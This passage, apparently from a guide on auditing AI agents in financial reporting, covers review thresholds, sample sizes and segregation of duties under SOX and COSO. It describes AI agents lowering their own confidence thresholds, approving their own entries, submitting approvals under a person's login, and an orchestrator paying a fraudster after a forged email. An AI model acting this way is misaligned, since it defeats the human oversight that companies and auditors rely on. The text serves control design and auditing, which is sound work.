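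The threshold in this example has to be validated because a score of 95% does not guarantee that 95% of such matches are correct. To validate it, the company has to run the agent on items whose correct treatment it already knows and count how many of those above the threshold are wrong. A vendor's update can also change what a given score means, so the monitoring has to continue even if nobody changes the threshold.

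If the company applies the same arrangement to its 12,000 invoices, automatic posting will let some errors through without review. Suppose 9,600 invoices clear the threshold and 1% of those are wrong, while 6% of the 2,400 in the queue are wrong. The total is 240 errors, as before. Assume again that the reviewer cannot see 25% of errors and catches 80% of the rest. A lower threshold would let through another 1,200 invoices, of which 4% are wrong.

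| Arrangement | Posted without review | Reviewed by a person | Still wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews everything | 0 | 12,000 | 96 |
| Higher threshold | 9,600 | 2,400 | 154 |
| Lower threshold | 10,800 | 1,200 | 182 |

The higher threshold removes 80% of the reviewing and adds 58 errors. This could be reasonable if the errors are small, and a reviewer with a fifth of the work may well catch more. Lowering the threshold halves the remaining work and adds 28 more errors. The queue gets shorter at once, but the errors may not show up for months. Emett and colleagues list "threshold creep", a gradual drift towards too much automation, among the risks of automatic posting. Requiring several people to approve a threshold change makes it harder for one manager with a backlog to cause that drift.

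No one individually approves the invoices that clear the threshold, such as the one for the office chairs. The four-eyes control applies instead to the rule for posting them. A few people approve the conditions under which thousands of invoices can post, and a mistake in that decision affects all of them. This is clearly reliance, because for most of the entries management has only the agent's output and its score.

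A confidence threshold also does little to catch errors that don't lower the agent's confidence score. The licence invoice might match its purchase order perfectly and score 99%, even though the entry charges the cost to the wrong year. A policy rule would work better, such as sending every invoice that mentions a subscription, licence or annual fee to the queue regardless of its score.

Too many items in the queue can also be a problem. In another example from the guidance, someone sets up a currency conversion incorrectly, and the agent flags many transactions between group companies as exceptions. The backlog delays the month-end close by two days. This is safer than posting wrong entries, but it would also pressure reviewers to clear the queue quickly.

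### Five ways to validate the output

Emett and colleagues describe five approaches a company can combine. The first is human review, which can range from redoing all the AI's work to sampling exceptions according to risk. Sampling only the exceptions would miss the confident mistakes, such as the licence.

The second, performance testing, runs the AI on cases with known answers. The company might assemble 500 old invoices and compare the agent's coding with the correct entries. The result depends heavily on which invoices go into the test. In one case in the guidance, a legal team's AI found contract clauses accurately in clean PDF files but much less accurately in scanned faxes. Likewise, if the test invoices include no annual contracts, the agent could score highly without being tested on prepaid costs.

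Multi-model validation compares the AI's output with that of an independent model or a fixed calculation. Data analytics monitoring checks many outputs for unusual patterns and can find errors that an approver would have no chance to catch. The guidance gives the example of a supplier that switches from monthly to quarterly bills. The AI does not adjust for the change and stops recording the monthly expense, so there is no entry for an approver to review. The accounting team finds the gap when it compares the month's expenses with what it expected.

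The fifth approach is review or certification by an independent third party. This may be the only way to learn much about a vendor's model. But a certificate for a general invoice product would not cover one company's account codes or the attachments its suppliers use.

The list comes largely from finance departments. According to KPMG's *AI's transformative role in financial reporting* (2025), Alphabet's controller presented the same five approaches at a conference two months before COSO published them. FEI, an association of finance executives that helps fund COSO, includes all but third-party validation in its own framework. This agreement shows what large companies find practical, but it is weaker evidence that the approaches work. Emett and colleagues call them emerging practice and do not report how many errors each one catches.

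### What the guidance leaves open

The guidance calls for human corroboration "proportionate to the risk" but does not set a minimum review time, a maximum workload or a detection rate. A company could describe its review as proportionate whether it gave all 570 of a day's invoices to one approver or divided them among ten. KPMG observes that the guidance on AI reliance focuses on what a reliable state requires and does not prescribe how to achieve it.

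Its suggested measurements do not fill the gap. For automated posting, they include how long exceptions wait and how often people reverse or override the AI. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* also recommends tracking override percentages. Under the earlier assumptions, a reviewer who sees every invoice catches 144 of the 240 errors and so overrides 1.2% of the agent's entries. A reviewer who approves everything overrides none, but so would a careful reviewer if the agent were perfect. The override rate therefore does not show whether the agent is excellent or the reviewer is inattentive.

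The SEC's staff gave good reasons to avoid universal numbers long before generative AI. Palmrose (2007) explained in *Statement by SEC Staff* why the SEC's guidance to management on section 404 would remain general. Some commenters on the draft wanted more detail, including on how much evidence different risks call for. The staff refused because "bright line" tests could produce evaluations that put form over substance, and that cost too much or missed material weaknesses.

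A fixed rule for reviewing AI work could easily go wrong in this way. A two-minute minimum per invoice would be too long for a phone bill and too short for a complicated service contract, and an approver could comply by leaving the screen open. A company required to show a 90% detection rate could test its reviewers with obvious mistakes. The right figure may also change with each new model. FEI's *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?* gives durability through such changes as a reason for its principles-based approach.

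These are strong arguments against setting one number for every company, but much weaker ones against having each company choose its own numbers and explain them. Without any figure, "proportionate" may come to mean whatever the current staff can get through.

Emett and colleagues come close to recommending such figures. They expect companies to set acceptable ranges for aspects of an AI system's performance, including accuracy, bias and data leakage. They also suggest periodic reviews of the effectiveness of "control operators," the people who carry out the controls, but do not explain how to measure it. A company could set similar standards for its approvers, such as the share of wrong-period entries they must catch before they handle annual contracts.

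## How Sarbanes-Oxley testing examines a human review of AI work

To test whether a review works under AS 2201, the auditor gathers evidence mostly about what the reviewer did rather than how many errors the reviewer caught. The standard does not set a detection rate for reviewers.

Suppose the company with 12,000 invoices a month also has 50 bank accounts. After each month-end, the AI agent compares the books with the bank statement for every account and explains the differences. The assistant controller, a senior accountant, then reviews and signs each of the 50 reconciliations. Her review is a management review control, in which a person reviews information and investigates what looks wrong.

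A company could have an employee check the AI agent's work before passing it to the reviewer. BDO's *Reviewing AI in Finance Processes*, which discusses journal entries, suggests a traditional audit approach would often still suit this arrangement, because two people see each item. If the AI submits its work straight to the reviewer, the AI becomes the preparer, and the auditor may have to examine the technology more closely.

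The PCAOB standard requires the auditor to test only the controls that matter in concluding whether the company has addressed the risk of misstatement. The auditor will probably test this review if few other controls would reveal that cash in the books is not in the bank.

### The walkthrough

Auditors often start with a walkthrough, in which they follow a transaction from its origin to the financial records, using the same documents and software as the staff. The auditor might pick a bank account where the books show $900,000 more than the bank statement at the end of March. The agent has explained the difference as a deposit in transit, meaning a customer's payment that has not yet reached the bank. The auditor would trace how the statement and the ledger data reached the agent, read the explanation, and ask the assistant controller to show how she checked it.

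The auditor should also ask questions beyond that one transaction, such as what happens if a bank statement arrives late, who can change the agent's instructions, and whether the agent can post an adjustment itself.

An auditor can ask a clerk who prepares a reconciliation how she tells a deposit in transit from a mistake, and her answer will probably still hold next month. An AI agent can answer the same question, but the auditor must check that answer too, and the agent may treat a similar difference another way next month.

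### Whether the review could catch a material error

The auditor next tests the review's design. Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11, which the PCAOB's staff issued in October 2013, explains how to do this for management reviews. The alert covers problems that inspectors had often found in audits of ICFR.

Much depends on the review's precision, roughly the size of the smallest misstatement it can reliably catch. The Center for Audit Quality's *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle* summarises the alert and lists the factors that affect precision. The table applies the six factors to the bank reconciliations.

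| Factor | What it could mean for the bank reconciliations |
|---|---|
| Objective of the review | Confirming every balance takes more detail than looking for accounts with unusual movements |
| Level of aggregation | Two opposite $3 million errors cancel out in a company-wide total but show up in separate accounts |
| Consistency of performance | A review that the assistant controller shortens in busy months is less precise in those months |
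| Correlation to relevant assertions (the claims that a figure in the accounts makes) | A bank statement is good evidence that cash exists, but may not show that a loan agreement restricts its use |
| Predictability of expectations | A deposit should arrive within days, so the reviewer knows what to look for |
| Criteria for investigation | A $25,000 limit leads to more investigations than a $150,000 limit |

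Whether the control's design is adequate can depend on how large a difference must be before it is investigated. Assume again that the company treats $5 million as material. If the assistant controller investigates only unexplained differences above $150,000, each of the 50 accounts could be wrong by almost that much, or nearly $7.5 million in total. A $25,000 limit reduces the possible total to $1.25 million. Errors would reach these totals only if they all ran in the same direction, which is unlikely with 50 clerks but less so with one agent that repeats a mistake.

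Even the lower limit does not flag the $900,000 difference, because the agent has already explained it and the screen shows an unexplained difference of zero. If the explanation were wrong and someone had entered the customer's payment twice, the books would overstate cash by $900,000, but the criteria would not require the reviewer to investigate. In effect, the agent decides which differences she investigates. A better design would apply the limit to explained differences too and require evidence for each one, such as an April statement showing that the deposit arrived.

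The auditor also considers whether the reviewer has the competence and authority the control needs. Here, competence includes knowing how quickly deposits normally clear and what kinds of mistakes this agent makes. Authority means that the assistant controller can reject a reconciliation and delay the month-end close until someone resolves the difference. If her manager routinely overrules her to meet the deadline, she lacks that authority, whatever her job title.

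### Checking the information behind the review

The assistant controller works from a report of ledger entries, a table of bank transactions and a list of unmatched items. If one of these omits an item, even a careful review may miss it. The Center for Audit Quality explains that when a control uses data or reports from the company's systems, the auditor needs to test the controls over the completeness and accuracy of that information as well as the review.

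The auditor tests accuracy, meaning that the items shown are right, by picking transactions from the agent's table and tracing them to the bank statement. To test completeness, meaning that no items are missing, the auditor picks transactions from the bank statement and looks for them in the table, because a sample drawn from the table cannot reveal a payment that the agent left out. The auditor would also check that the ledger report covers the right accounts and dates and that its total agrees with the general ledger, the company's main accounting record.

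A bank statement is useful partly because it comes from outside the company. But once the agent has copied the transactions into a table, the reviewer is relying on information the company produced. With a fixed report, the auditor can test the logic and then check that nobody has changed it. A model that writes a new table every month could drop a line in any of them, so someone has to compare each table with the original. It may take less work to import the statement with ordinary software and use the agent only for the explanations.

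Documents that appear to come from outside the company also need some care. In an autumn 2025 speech, *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency*, a PCAOB board member noted that employees can now produce fake receipts in seconds by prompting a chatbot.

### Why a signature proves little

The auditor can test the review's operation in four ways. AS 2201 ranks them by how much evidence they ordinarily provide, from least to most: asking people, observing them, inspecting documents, and re-performing the control. Asking people is not enough by itself to conclude that a control works.

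Checking for a signature counts as inspecting a document, but it provides "little or no evidence by itself", according to the Center for Audit Quality. The assistant controller's signature looks the same whether she spent an hour or two seconds on the reconciliation. The auditor needs to see how she identified and investigated significant differences and why she reached her conclusions.

For the $900,000, good evidence would be a record that she searched the April bank statement for the deposit, didn't find it, and asked the team that handles customer payments, who then discovered the duplicate entry. A correcting entry should follow, and the dates should match this order of events. Several rejected reconciliations over the year would also suggest that she was reading them, although a very accurate agent might give her few reasons to reject one.

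Months in which nothing goes wrong are harder to test because they leave no investigation to inspect. The assistant controller can help by noting which items exceeded the limit and what she compared them with. The auditor can then re-perform the review by applying the company's criteria to the original statement and comparing the results with hers. It is best to do this before reading her notes or the agent's explanations, so that the check is independent.

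Companies and auditors have disagreed for years about how much reviewers should write down. Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt (2020), in *Perspectives on Management Review Controls*, drew on 24 interviews with accounting staff at eight public companies and eight interviews with the companies' audit teams. Company staff often felt that auditors wanted a record of every detail, including data, discussions and thought processes. Staff also complained that answering one request led to further questions, and that the extra records brought little or no improvement.

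These are the views of people who bear the cost, and the study did not measure whether more documentation led reviewers to catch more errors. But AI strengthens their case against judging a review by the length of its notes. A model can easily write a page of plausible review comments. Two lines naming the statement the reviewer opened and the deposit she looked for would be more useful, because the auditor can check them.

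### What 25 clean items show

The 50 accounts produce 600 reviews a year, so the auditor will normally test a sample. A deviation is a review that the assistant controller did not perform as prescribed, for example because she skipped it or accepted a large deposit in transit without evidence. If the true deviation rate is *p*, a randomly chosen review has a probability of 1 − *p* of being clean. The probability that all *n* reviews in a sample are clean is:

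(1 − *p*)^*n*

To have 90% confidence that the deviation rate is below *p*, the auditor needs a sample large enough that a rate of *p* would produce a completely clean result no more than 10% of the time. Calling that 10% *α*, the condition is:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ *α*

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(*α*). Because ln(1 − *p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, so the smallest sufficient sample is:

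*n* = ln(*α*)/ln(1 − *p*), rounded up

For a 9% deviation rate and 90% confidence, the formula gives 24.4, rounded up to 25 items. If all 25 reviews are clean, the tester can therefore conclude only that the deviation rate is below about 9%, which would still allow around 50 deficient reviews in the year. Stronger conclusions need much larger samples.

| Deviation rate to rule out | Clean items needed at 90% confidence | Clean items needed at 95% confidence |
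|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 2% | 114 | 149 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |

If one of the 25 reviews is a deviation, the upper limit on the deviation rate at 90% confidence rises from about 9% to about 15%. This does not automatically mean the control has failed, since AS 2201 allows for some deviations. The auditor has to consider what went wrong and whether to test more. Auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is.

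The formula also assumes that the auditor selects items at random from a much larger population, so a sample of 25 reviews taken only from June can't support a conclusion about December. A company with only one bank account has just 12 monthly reviews a year, too few for the formula to apply. If the reviewer skipped two of them and the auditor tests three months at random, the auditor has a 55% chance of missing both.

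A reviewer can follow every step, and so have a low deviation rate, yet still be poor at spotting mistakes. If the agent gets 2% of the reconciliations wrong, there is a 60% chance that a sample of 25 contains no wrong ones for her to catch.

By the same formula, the auditor would need to see 11 wrong reconciliations, and find that the assistant controller had caught them all, to be 90% confident that she catches more than 80% of errors. At a 2% error rate, the auditor would have to re-perform about 550 of the year's 600 reconciliations to find 11 wrong ones. The company could supply enough cases much sooner by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real items.

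### Why auditors can't test an agent like a fixed program

Auditors can often test an automated control with far fewer items than a manual one. Suppose ordinary software matches a ledger entry to a bank transaction only if the amounts and reference numbers are identical and the dates are within three days of each other. The software will apply that rule the same way every time, so one example of each situation, such as a matching pair and a pair with different amounts, may be enough to show how it will treat the rest.

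The auditor may also be able to carry the result into later years, which AS 2201 calls benchmarking. The auditor must confirm that the control has not changed since the last test, and that the company has effective controls over program changes, access and computer operations. The auditor can then conclude, without repeating the previous year's specific tests of the control's operation, that it still works. After some time, the auditor has to test the control again to establish a new baseline.

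The argument for testing one example is undermined when an agent's output varies between runs. If the agent gets 2% of reconciliations wrong, a single test will pass 98% of the time. Some systems can produce the same output every time for the same input, which makes a test repeatable. But next month's bank statement is a new input, and the agent has no simple matching rule from which the auditor could predict its answer.

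Model updates undermine the argument for carrying a test result forward. AS 2201 describes benchmarking as especially effective for purchased software when changes are unlikely, for example because the vendor doesn't let customers alter the code. A company that uses an AI model over the internet usually can't alter it either, but the vendor can. The company might negotiate to keep one version for the whole year, which would help show that the model had not changed. The auditor would still need more than one example to judge the model's accuracy.

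More than the model must stay the same. AS 2201 warns that an automated control may depend on related data, such as the table of rates in an interest calculation. For an agent, the equivalents include its prompts and the documents it uses. Even unchanged software can stop working when the business changes. The standard gives the example of a control designed for positive amounts only, which fails when credits begin to appear.

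AS 2201 generally treats automated controls as lower-risk than those that depend on a person, if the relevant IT controls are effective. That assumption is much weaker for an AI agent, which can misread a statement even when nobody has tampered with it. Emett and colleagues list opaque reasoning, model drift (gradual changes in a model's behaviour) and rapid configuration changes among the risks of generative AI.

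The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), which sets standards for audits of private US companies, also distinguishes AI from ordinary automation. Its October 2026 practice aid discusses how the difference may affect the auditor's assessment of risk, according to *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026). The aid advises auditors to find out early how far a company relies on AI in its financial reporting.

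If a vendor runs the agent, the auditor may be able to use a SOC 1 report. In this report, another auditor examines the vendor's controls that matter to its customers' financial reporting. A report that describes the controls without testing them provides no evidence that they work. If the report covers January to September and the vendor replaces the model in November, the auditor has to ask about the change and may need more evidence.

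The auditor can also test the company's own checks on the vendor's work. AS 2201's examples include independently re-performing selected items and comparing output with source documents. A thorough review by the assistant controller would do both, so the auditor might need much less evidence about the model itself. But if management relies on the AI's output in COSO's sense, the auditor has no independent check to test.

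A change late in the year is also a problem, because the auditor's opinion on ICFR applies at year-end and the controls must have operated long enough before then to be tested. A company that gives its reconciliations to an agent in November will have only two month-ends to test by 31 December. The 50 accounts would provide 100 reviews, but the auditor would not know how well the control works in a quieter month or after a staff change or another model update.

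### Grading what the auditor finds

Suppose that in four of the 25 sampled reviews, the assistant controller accepted large deposits in transit without checking that they had arrived. Even if all the deposits turn out to be real, the company still has a deficiency in operation, and its severity depends on what could have gone wrong.

If deposits in transit across all the accounts total $8 million at a typical month-end, the possible misstatement exceeds the company's $5 million materiality threshold. The auditor must then judge whether there is a reasonable possibility that a misstatement of that size would go undetected. A history of duplicate entries would make that more likely. AS 2201 does not require a numerical probability, but the auditor should consider what would satisfy prudent officials managing their own affairs.

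A separate check by treasury staff could reduce the severity. If they confirm every day that each expected deposit above $50,000 has reached the bank, they would probably catch a false one before it became material. The auditor's own work cannot reduce the severity, because under AS 2201 the auditor's procedures are not part of the company's internal control, even though confirming every balance with the banks may establish that the accounts are right.

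The auditor should also look for a common cause. If someone changed the agent's instructions without approval, the same change might affect invoice coding as well as bank reconciliations. The Center for Audit Quality notes that one deficiency in IT controls can weaken important controls over several accounts, even though the IT control was not itself meant to catch misstatements.

AS 2201 does not require the auditor to search for deficiencies that, alone or together, are less severe than a material weakness. A reviewer who misses most $2,000 errors might therefore pass every year if those errors could not add up to a material amount. A company that cares about such errors has to measure them itself.

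### The PCAOB's position on AI

As of November 2026, the PCAOB had no AI-specific standard among its current projects. According to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, its staff were planning guidance for auditors on companies' use of AI in financial reporting and on auditors' own use of it. The PCAOB and the SEC now call AI "super intelligence". The PCAOB is also studying new technologies more broadly and may propose amendments to existing standards. In the meantime, auditors must apply AS 2201, which dates from 2007.

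PCAOB staff reported in *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024) that some companies were using generative AI to help prepare reconciliations. Companies told the staff that opaque tools and inconsistent output raised doubts about whether auditors could check the results. Some audit firms warned that AI could increase existing risks to segregation of duties.

Pressure for guidance has grown since then. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025) reported that Christina Ho, a PCAOB member, thought the board had fallen behind and wanted principle-based guidance on model validation, documentation and quality control. The board member who warned about fake receipts also said that the PCAOB must not "wait and see". In 2026, the board received 71 letters about its strategic priorities, and Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Unveils Draft Strategic Plan for 2026-2030,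 Seeks Public Feedback* lists clear guidance on technology and AI among their main themes. Hood (2026), in *PCAOB's Logothetis*, reported that the chair, Jim Logothetis, thinks AI will make accounting stronger but can do only part of an auditor's job.

The SEC has also avoided detailed rules. Ho's *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* reports that SEC staff were considering a set of reminders because the technology was changing quickly. In June 2025, an SEC official had named risk assessment and the ability to retrace an algorithm's steps as key safeguards, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting* (2025).

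On 3 December 2026, the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, published a statement on AI in financial reporting, subtitled "The Guiding Principles Still Hold" (Newsroom America, *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). A Chinese news report, 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), summarised the statement as saying that management remains responsible for the financial statements and internal control and cannot pass that responsibility to a technology vendor.

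The existing principles work fairly well for the human review. An auditor can examine the review's precision, the reviewer's competence and the evidence of her work much as if a clerk had prepared the reconciliations. The principles help less when a company relies on the agent itself. AS 2201 explains when an auditor can carry forward a test of an unchanged program, but not how many examples are enough to test a model whose output might differ next time. Until the PCAOB's staff publish their guidance, each audit firm has to decide that itself.

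Public evidence about how these controls fail is also limited. KPMG (2026) identified five main themes in the causes of material weaknesses that companies reported in 2025: poor documentation and procedures, too few skilled accounting staff, IT and access problems, poor separation of duties or control design, and inadequate disclosure controls. These themes were much the same as in earlier years, and AI was not among them. But such broad categories could hide failures involving AI. For example, a company whose agent could both prepare and approve an entry might well report the problem as poor separation of duties.

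## Who counts as preparer and reviewer when agents do the work

Segregation of duties depends on knowing who did what. When a clerk prepares an entry and a manager approves it, the system's log usually shows who did each step. More people are involved when an AI agent prepares the entry, and the log may record only one or two of them.

### Five parties behind one entry

In the earlier example of the $18,000 software licence, an accounts payable supervisor gives the agent the invoice and tells it to prepare an entry. A finance systems analyst wrote the agent's standing instructions, chose the documents it can consult and set its confidence threshold. The agent codes the invoice using a model that an outside vendor supplies and can update. A manager then approves the entry.

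These five roles make ten pairs. The table gives an example of what could go wrong if one party held both roles in a pair. The severity ratings are rough judgements that assume other parties hold the remaining three roles.

| Roles joined in one party | Conflict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing and approving | Serious | The supervisor asks for a false entry and then approves it |
| Configuring and approving | Serious | The analyst tells the agent to skip a check for one supplier, then approves that supplier's invoices |
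| Preparing and approving | Serious | The agent approves its own entry, mistake included |
| Supplying the model and approving | Serious | The vendor's reviewing model has the same blind spots as its coding model |
| Configuring and preparing | Serious | The agent lowers its own confidence threshold to clear a backlog |
| Instructing and configuring | Moderate | The supervisor changes the coding rules so that a doubtful request looks routine |
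| Instructing and preparing | Moderate | The agent creates its own tasks, so no person has decided that an entry is needed |
| Configuring and supplying the model | Moderate | The vendor changes a default setting, and nobody at the company retests the agent |
| Instructing and supplying the model | Usually minor | The vendor's software starts jobs on a schedule the company did not choose |
| Preparing and supplying the model | Usually minor | The agent codes its own vendor's invoices |

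Most of the serious conflicts involve the approver, because an independent approver can stop a bad entry whatever happened earlier. An agent that can change its own settings is also dangerous, because it can affect which of its entries reach an approver.

A small company that cannot assign each role to a different person should protect the approver's independence first. For example, one employee could both configure and instruct the agent if the owner checks each entry against the original documents before approving it.

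### Why the person who configures the agent should not approve its output

In COSO's guidance, Emett and colleagues advise companies to separate control of an AI system's settings from the authority to approve or review its output. They list conflicts between the two among the main risks of automatic posting and suggest that companies consider how someone could commit fraud by changing those settings.

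The analyst could commit fraud by adding one line to the agent's instructions, telling it to treat invoices from a relative's consulting firm as matched even without a purchase order. If the analyst also approves invoices, he can approve these himself, and the entries will look like all the others. A different approver would have a chance to notice that nobody ordered the work.

The rule also helps when everyone is honest. Suppose the analyst wrongly believes that the company charges annual licences to the month in which it pays them. He writes this into the agent's instructions, and the agent follows it. If he were also the approver, the $18,000 charge would look right to him. A second model or a longer review would not help him, because he has misunderstood the accounting policy. He may also be reluctant to reject many entries from a system he built.

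It would be reasonable to argue that the analyst should approve the entries, because he probably knows better than anyone how the agent fails, and a manager who has never seen its instructions may not know where to look. But the company can use his knowledge without making him the approver. He could list the agent's common mistakes for the approvers or investigate the entries they reject.

Deciding who counts as configuring the agent is harder. Someone who changes its prompts or thresholds clearly does, but if the agent consults the company's coding guide, editing the guide also changes its behaviour. The guide's author may be a senior accountant who approves entries every day and has never opened the AI system. By the logic of COSO's rule, she should not approve entries that depend on her recent edit until someone else has approved the edit.

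*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes software that can enforce separation of duties for documents that agents use. In its "governed" mode, a new version stays a draft until a reviewer other than its author approves it, and even someone with full reviewing rights cannot publish their own version. The server enforces this rule, so users cannot bypass it by altering the interface. But the default mode is "ungoverned", in which new documents are approved automatically and agents can use them at once, so a company that keeps the default gets no separation of duties from the software.

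Approvers can also configure an agent without meaning to. If the agent saves a manager's corrections as instructions, a manager who recodes one invoice sets a rule for all similar ones. If the new code is wrong, she may approve dozens of later entries that repeat her mistake. The company could have someone else approve saved corrections before they take effect, or at least show approvers which entries depend on saved corrections.

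### Approving one's own request

A manager tells the agent to record $60,000 for consulting work that the supplier has not billed yet. The agent picks the accounts, writes a description and saves the entry as pending under its own user name. The manager then finds the entry in her approval queue and approves it.

The log shows two different user names, so the entry passes the usual rule against approving one's own entries. But only one person decided that the company owed $60,000. If she made up the figure to shift profit into another quarter, no one else had a chance to object.

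When a manager had a clerk prepare an entry for a consultant's work, the clerk might have asked for the contract. An agent can be configured to request it too, but it would probably accept a plausible sentence from the manager instead. The simplest remedy is to treat the person who gave the instruction as a preparer alongside the agent, and have someone else approve the entry. This requires the system to record who gave the instruction.

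GitHub, a platform where many companies store and review software, already applies a rule of this kind to code. A developer who wants to change a program opens a pull request, which shows the proposed change so that colleagues can review it before anyone merges it into the main version. GitHub's Copilot agent can write the change and open the pull request itself. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if the repository (the store that holds a program's code) requires approvals, your approval of a Copilot pull request does not count toward the required number, and another reviewer must approve it. Under an earlier version of GitHub's instructions, the person who asked Copilot for the pull request could approve it, but that approval did not count.

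The principle is less clear when a reviewer asks for corrections. On GitHub, a reviewer can tell Copilot in a comment to change its work. She has then also instructed the agent, so if she approves the new version, she is partly approving her own request. The same is true of the approver described earlier, who rejected the $18,000 charge, had the agent correct it to $4,500 and approved the result.

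Sending every corrected entry to a third person would discourage approvers from correcting anything. A company could let approvers sign off on their own corrections to the account or the period if they record the evidence, such as a calculation. Someone else should approve corrections that change who gets paid or increase the amount.

### What this means for changes to financial software

These rules matter for Sarbanes-Oxley because software changes can affect the accounts as much as entries do. Suppose the company's payment software holds any invoice that exceeds its purchase order by more than 1%, and a developer asks a coding agent to raise this limit to 10%. If the change goes live without a second person's approval, the software will pay suppliers who overcharge by up to 10%. Auditors therefore test controls over program changes.

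GitHub's rule for Copilot prevents the developer who asked for a change from counting as the second person, but only in repositories that require approvals. The rule also depends on GitHub having a record of who asked. If another company's agent opens the pull request under its own account, GitHub may not have that record. The person who instructed the agent could then approve the change, which would show two names, the agent's and that person's.

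The reviewer does not have to be a person either. GitHub announced that Copilot's approval can count toward the required number of approvals for a pull request (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is in public preview and off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had announced that Copilot could automatically review pull requests written by Copilot's agent. A company that turns on both features should test whether Copilot's approval can satisfy the requirement for a change that Copilot wrote.

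Anthropic followed with Claude Approvals, one of three agents in a product it launched on 23 November 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Claude Ship*). A company writes a policy file that sets how many people must approve changes to each part of its code and where Claude may approve them. Anthropic's documentation, *Claude Approvals*, suggests requiring two people for billing code and fewer for routine files.

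The documentation also warns about several ways in which a change can go live without anyone but its author looking at it:

- The policy calls the required people "seats", and the author can fill one, so a policy with one seat requires nobody else.
- With no seats, a change written by a bot can go live without any person looking at it.
- If GitHub requires one approval, Claude's can be that approval.
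- Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed, because permission to approve does not start a review by itself.

Requiring "one approval" could therefore mean quite different things at two companies that use the same software. The policy file is also part of the control. Once the other prerequisites are in place, anyone who can merge a policy file into the main version of the code can turn the feature on, so changes to that file should need at least as much approval as changes to the billing code.

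Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026) describes a case from October 2026, reported in a paper by Adam Manji, the technical lead at the fintech startup Bashi AI. The article is AI-generated, so its figures deserve some caution. It reports that while merges needed a second person, a coding agent submitted all 86 approvals that Manji's account gave to his engineers' pull requests. Of 263 merges, 71 (27%) relied only on an approval of this kind. GitHub recorded each approval as Manji's own, and he had kept no record of which ones he had decided and which he had delegated.

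If an auditor had picked 25 of those merges at random, about seven would have depended on the agent's approval. Each would have shown an engineer's name and Manji's, and would have passed a test that only required two different people.

A better test of a software change would check who requested it, who or what wrote it, whether a person approved it, and whether the approved version is the one that went live. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), companies can now identify Copilot's reviews through fields that label them explicitly. Those labels would not help with an agent that uses a person's login, so companies also need to give agents their own accounts and bar them from approving anything through a person's account.

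### When one agent directs several others

Some companies use an orchestrating agent, which divides a job into tasks and hands them to specialised agents. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) gives the example of an orchestrator that has one agent match invoices, another research discrepancies and a third message suppliers, and then sends the result for final approval. KPMG warns that such a workflow can combine roles that the company had kept separate.

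Suppose a company gives one agent access to supplier records, another to the invoice system and a third to the bank, where it can release payments of up to $5,000 without a person's approval. An email that seems to come from the company's cleaning contractor announces a new bank account and attaches an invoice for $4,800. The orchestrator tells the first agent to update the account number, the second to enter the invoice and the third to pay it, and the money goes to a fraudster.

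Each agent stayed within its permissions, and a review of any one system would have found no conflict. But the orchestrator could direct all three agents. A clerk with logins to all three systems would have had the same power, and most auditors would have objected to that immediately. The agents are also unlikely to check each other's work. KPMG notes that an agent may rely on another's flawed output because validating that output is not part of its task.

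*Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes a larger example from an unnamed technology company. When an agent in the sales system closed a deal, other agents posted the revenue, bought services from outside firms to fulfil the contract and updated the salesperson's commission. Every access review passed, but after nine months an internal auditor compared the figures across systems and found 87 deals on which the commission exceeded the company's margin after outside costs. Acciarri and Sullivan work at PwC, which advises companies on such problems, and the example is better read as an illustration than as evidence of how often this happens.

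That case involved no theft, and four human departments that rarely spoke to each other could have made the same mistake. Each system's controls covered only its own step, so the company had no control over the deal as a whole. Acciarri and Sullivan recommend giving every transaction an identifier that follows it through all the systems, testing for conflicts along the whole chain, and including the orchestration software in Sarbanes-Oxley assessments.

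An orchestrator may also choose who reviews an item. Emett and colleagues describe an internal audit department whose AI sent work to a junior employee because someone had tagged staff expertise incorrectly. The department added a second check on the routing of high-risk work. An agent could similarly send an invoice to a manager who reports to the person who ordered the goods. Emett and colleagues recommend simulating routing changes before they go live and requiring several people to approve them.

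Shared service accounts make all of this worse. A service account is a login for software instead of a person, and a company may use one for all its agents for convenience. The account must have every permission that any of the agents needs, so each agent gets all of them. The invoice agent in the example could then also edit supplier records and release payments, though nobody intended this. The log would show the same account name for all three steps, so an investigator could not easily tell which agent did what.

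Each agent should therefore have its own identity, with only the permissions its task requires. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, also propose that every running copy of an agent have a lasting identifier, a registered purpose and a named human owner. Separate identities would not have stopped the $4,800 payment, because the orchestrator would still have directed all three agents. To stop it, the company would need a control that the orchestrator cannot operate, such as having an employee call the contractor on a known number before any change of bank details takes effect.

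### Why an approval should apply to one exact item

A manager who approves a payment approves a specific amount to a specific account. An agent may produce several versions of the same payment because it retries after an error or finds a newer invoice. If the system records only that the manager approved "the cleaning contractor's July invoice", the agent could send a version she never saw.

Software can prevent this by binding the approval to the item's contents. It works roughly as follows:

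1. The system calculates a fingerprint from the payee, account number, amount, date and accounting treatment. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that changes if any of these details changes.
2. The manager sees those details and approves them, and the system stores the fingerprint with the approval.
3. Just before the payment goes out, separate software recalculates the fingerprint and compares it with the stored one.
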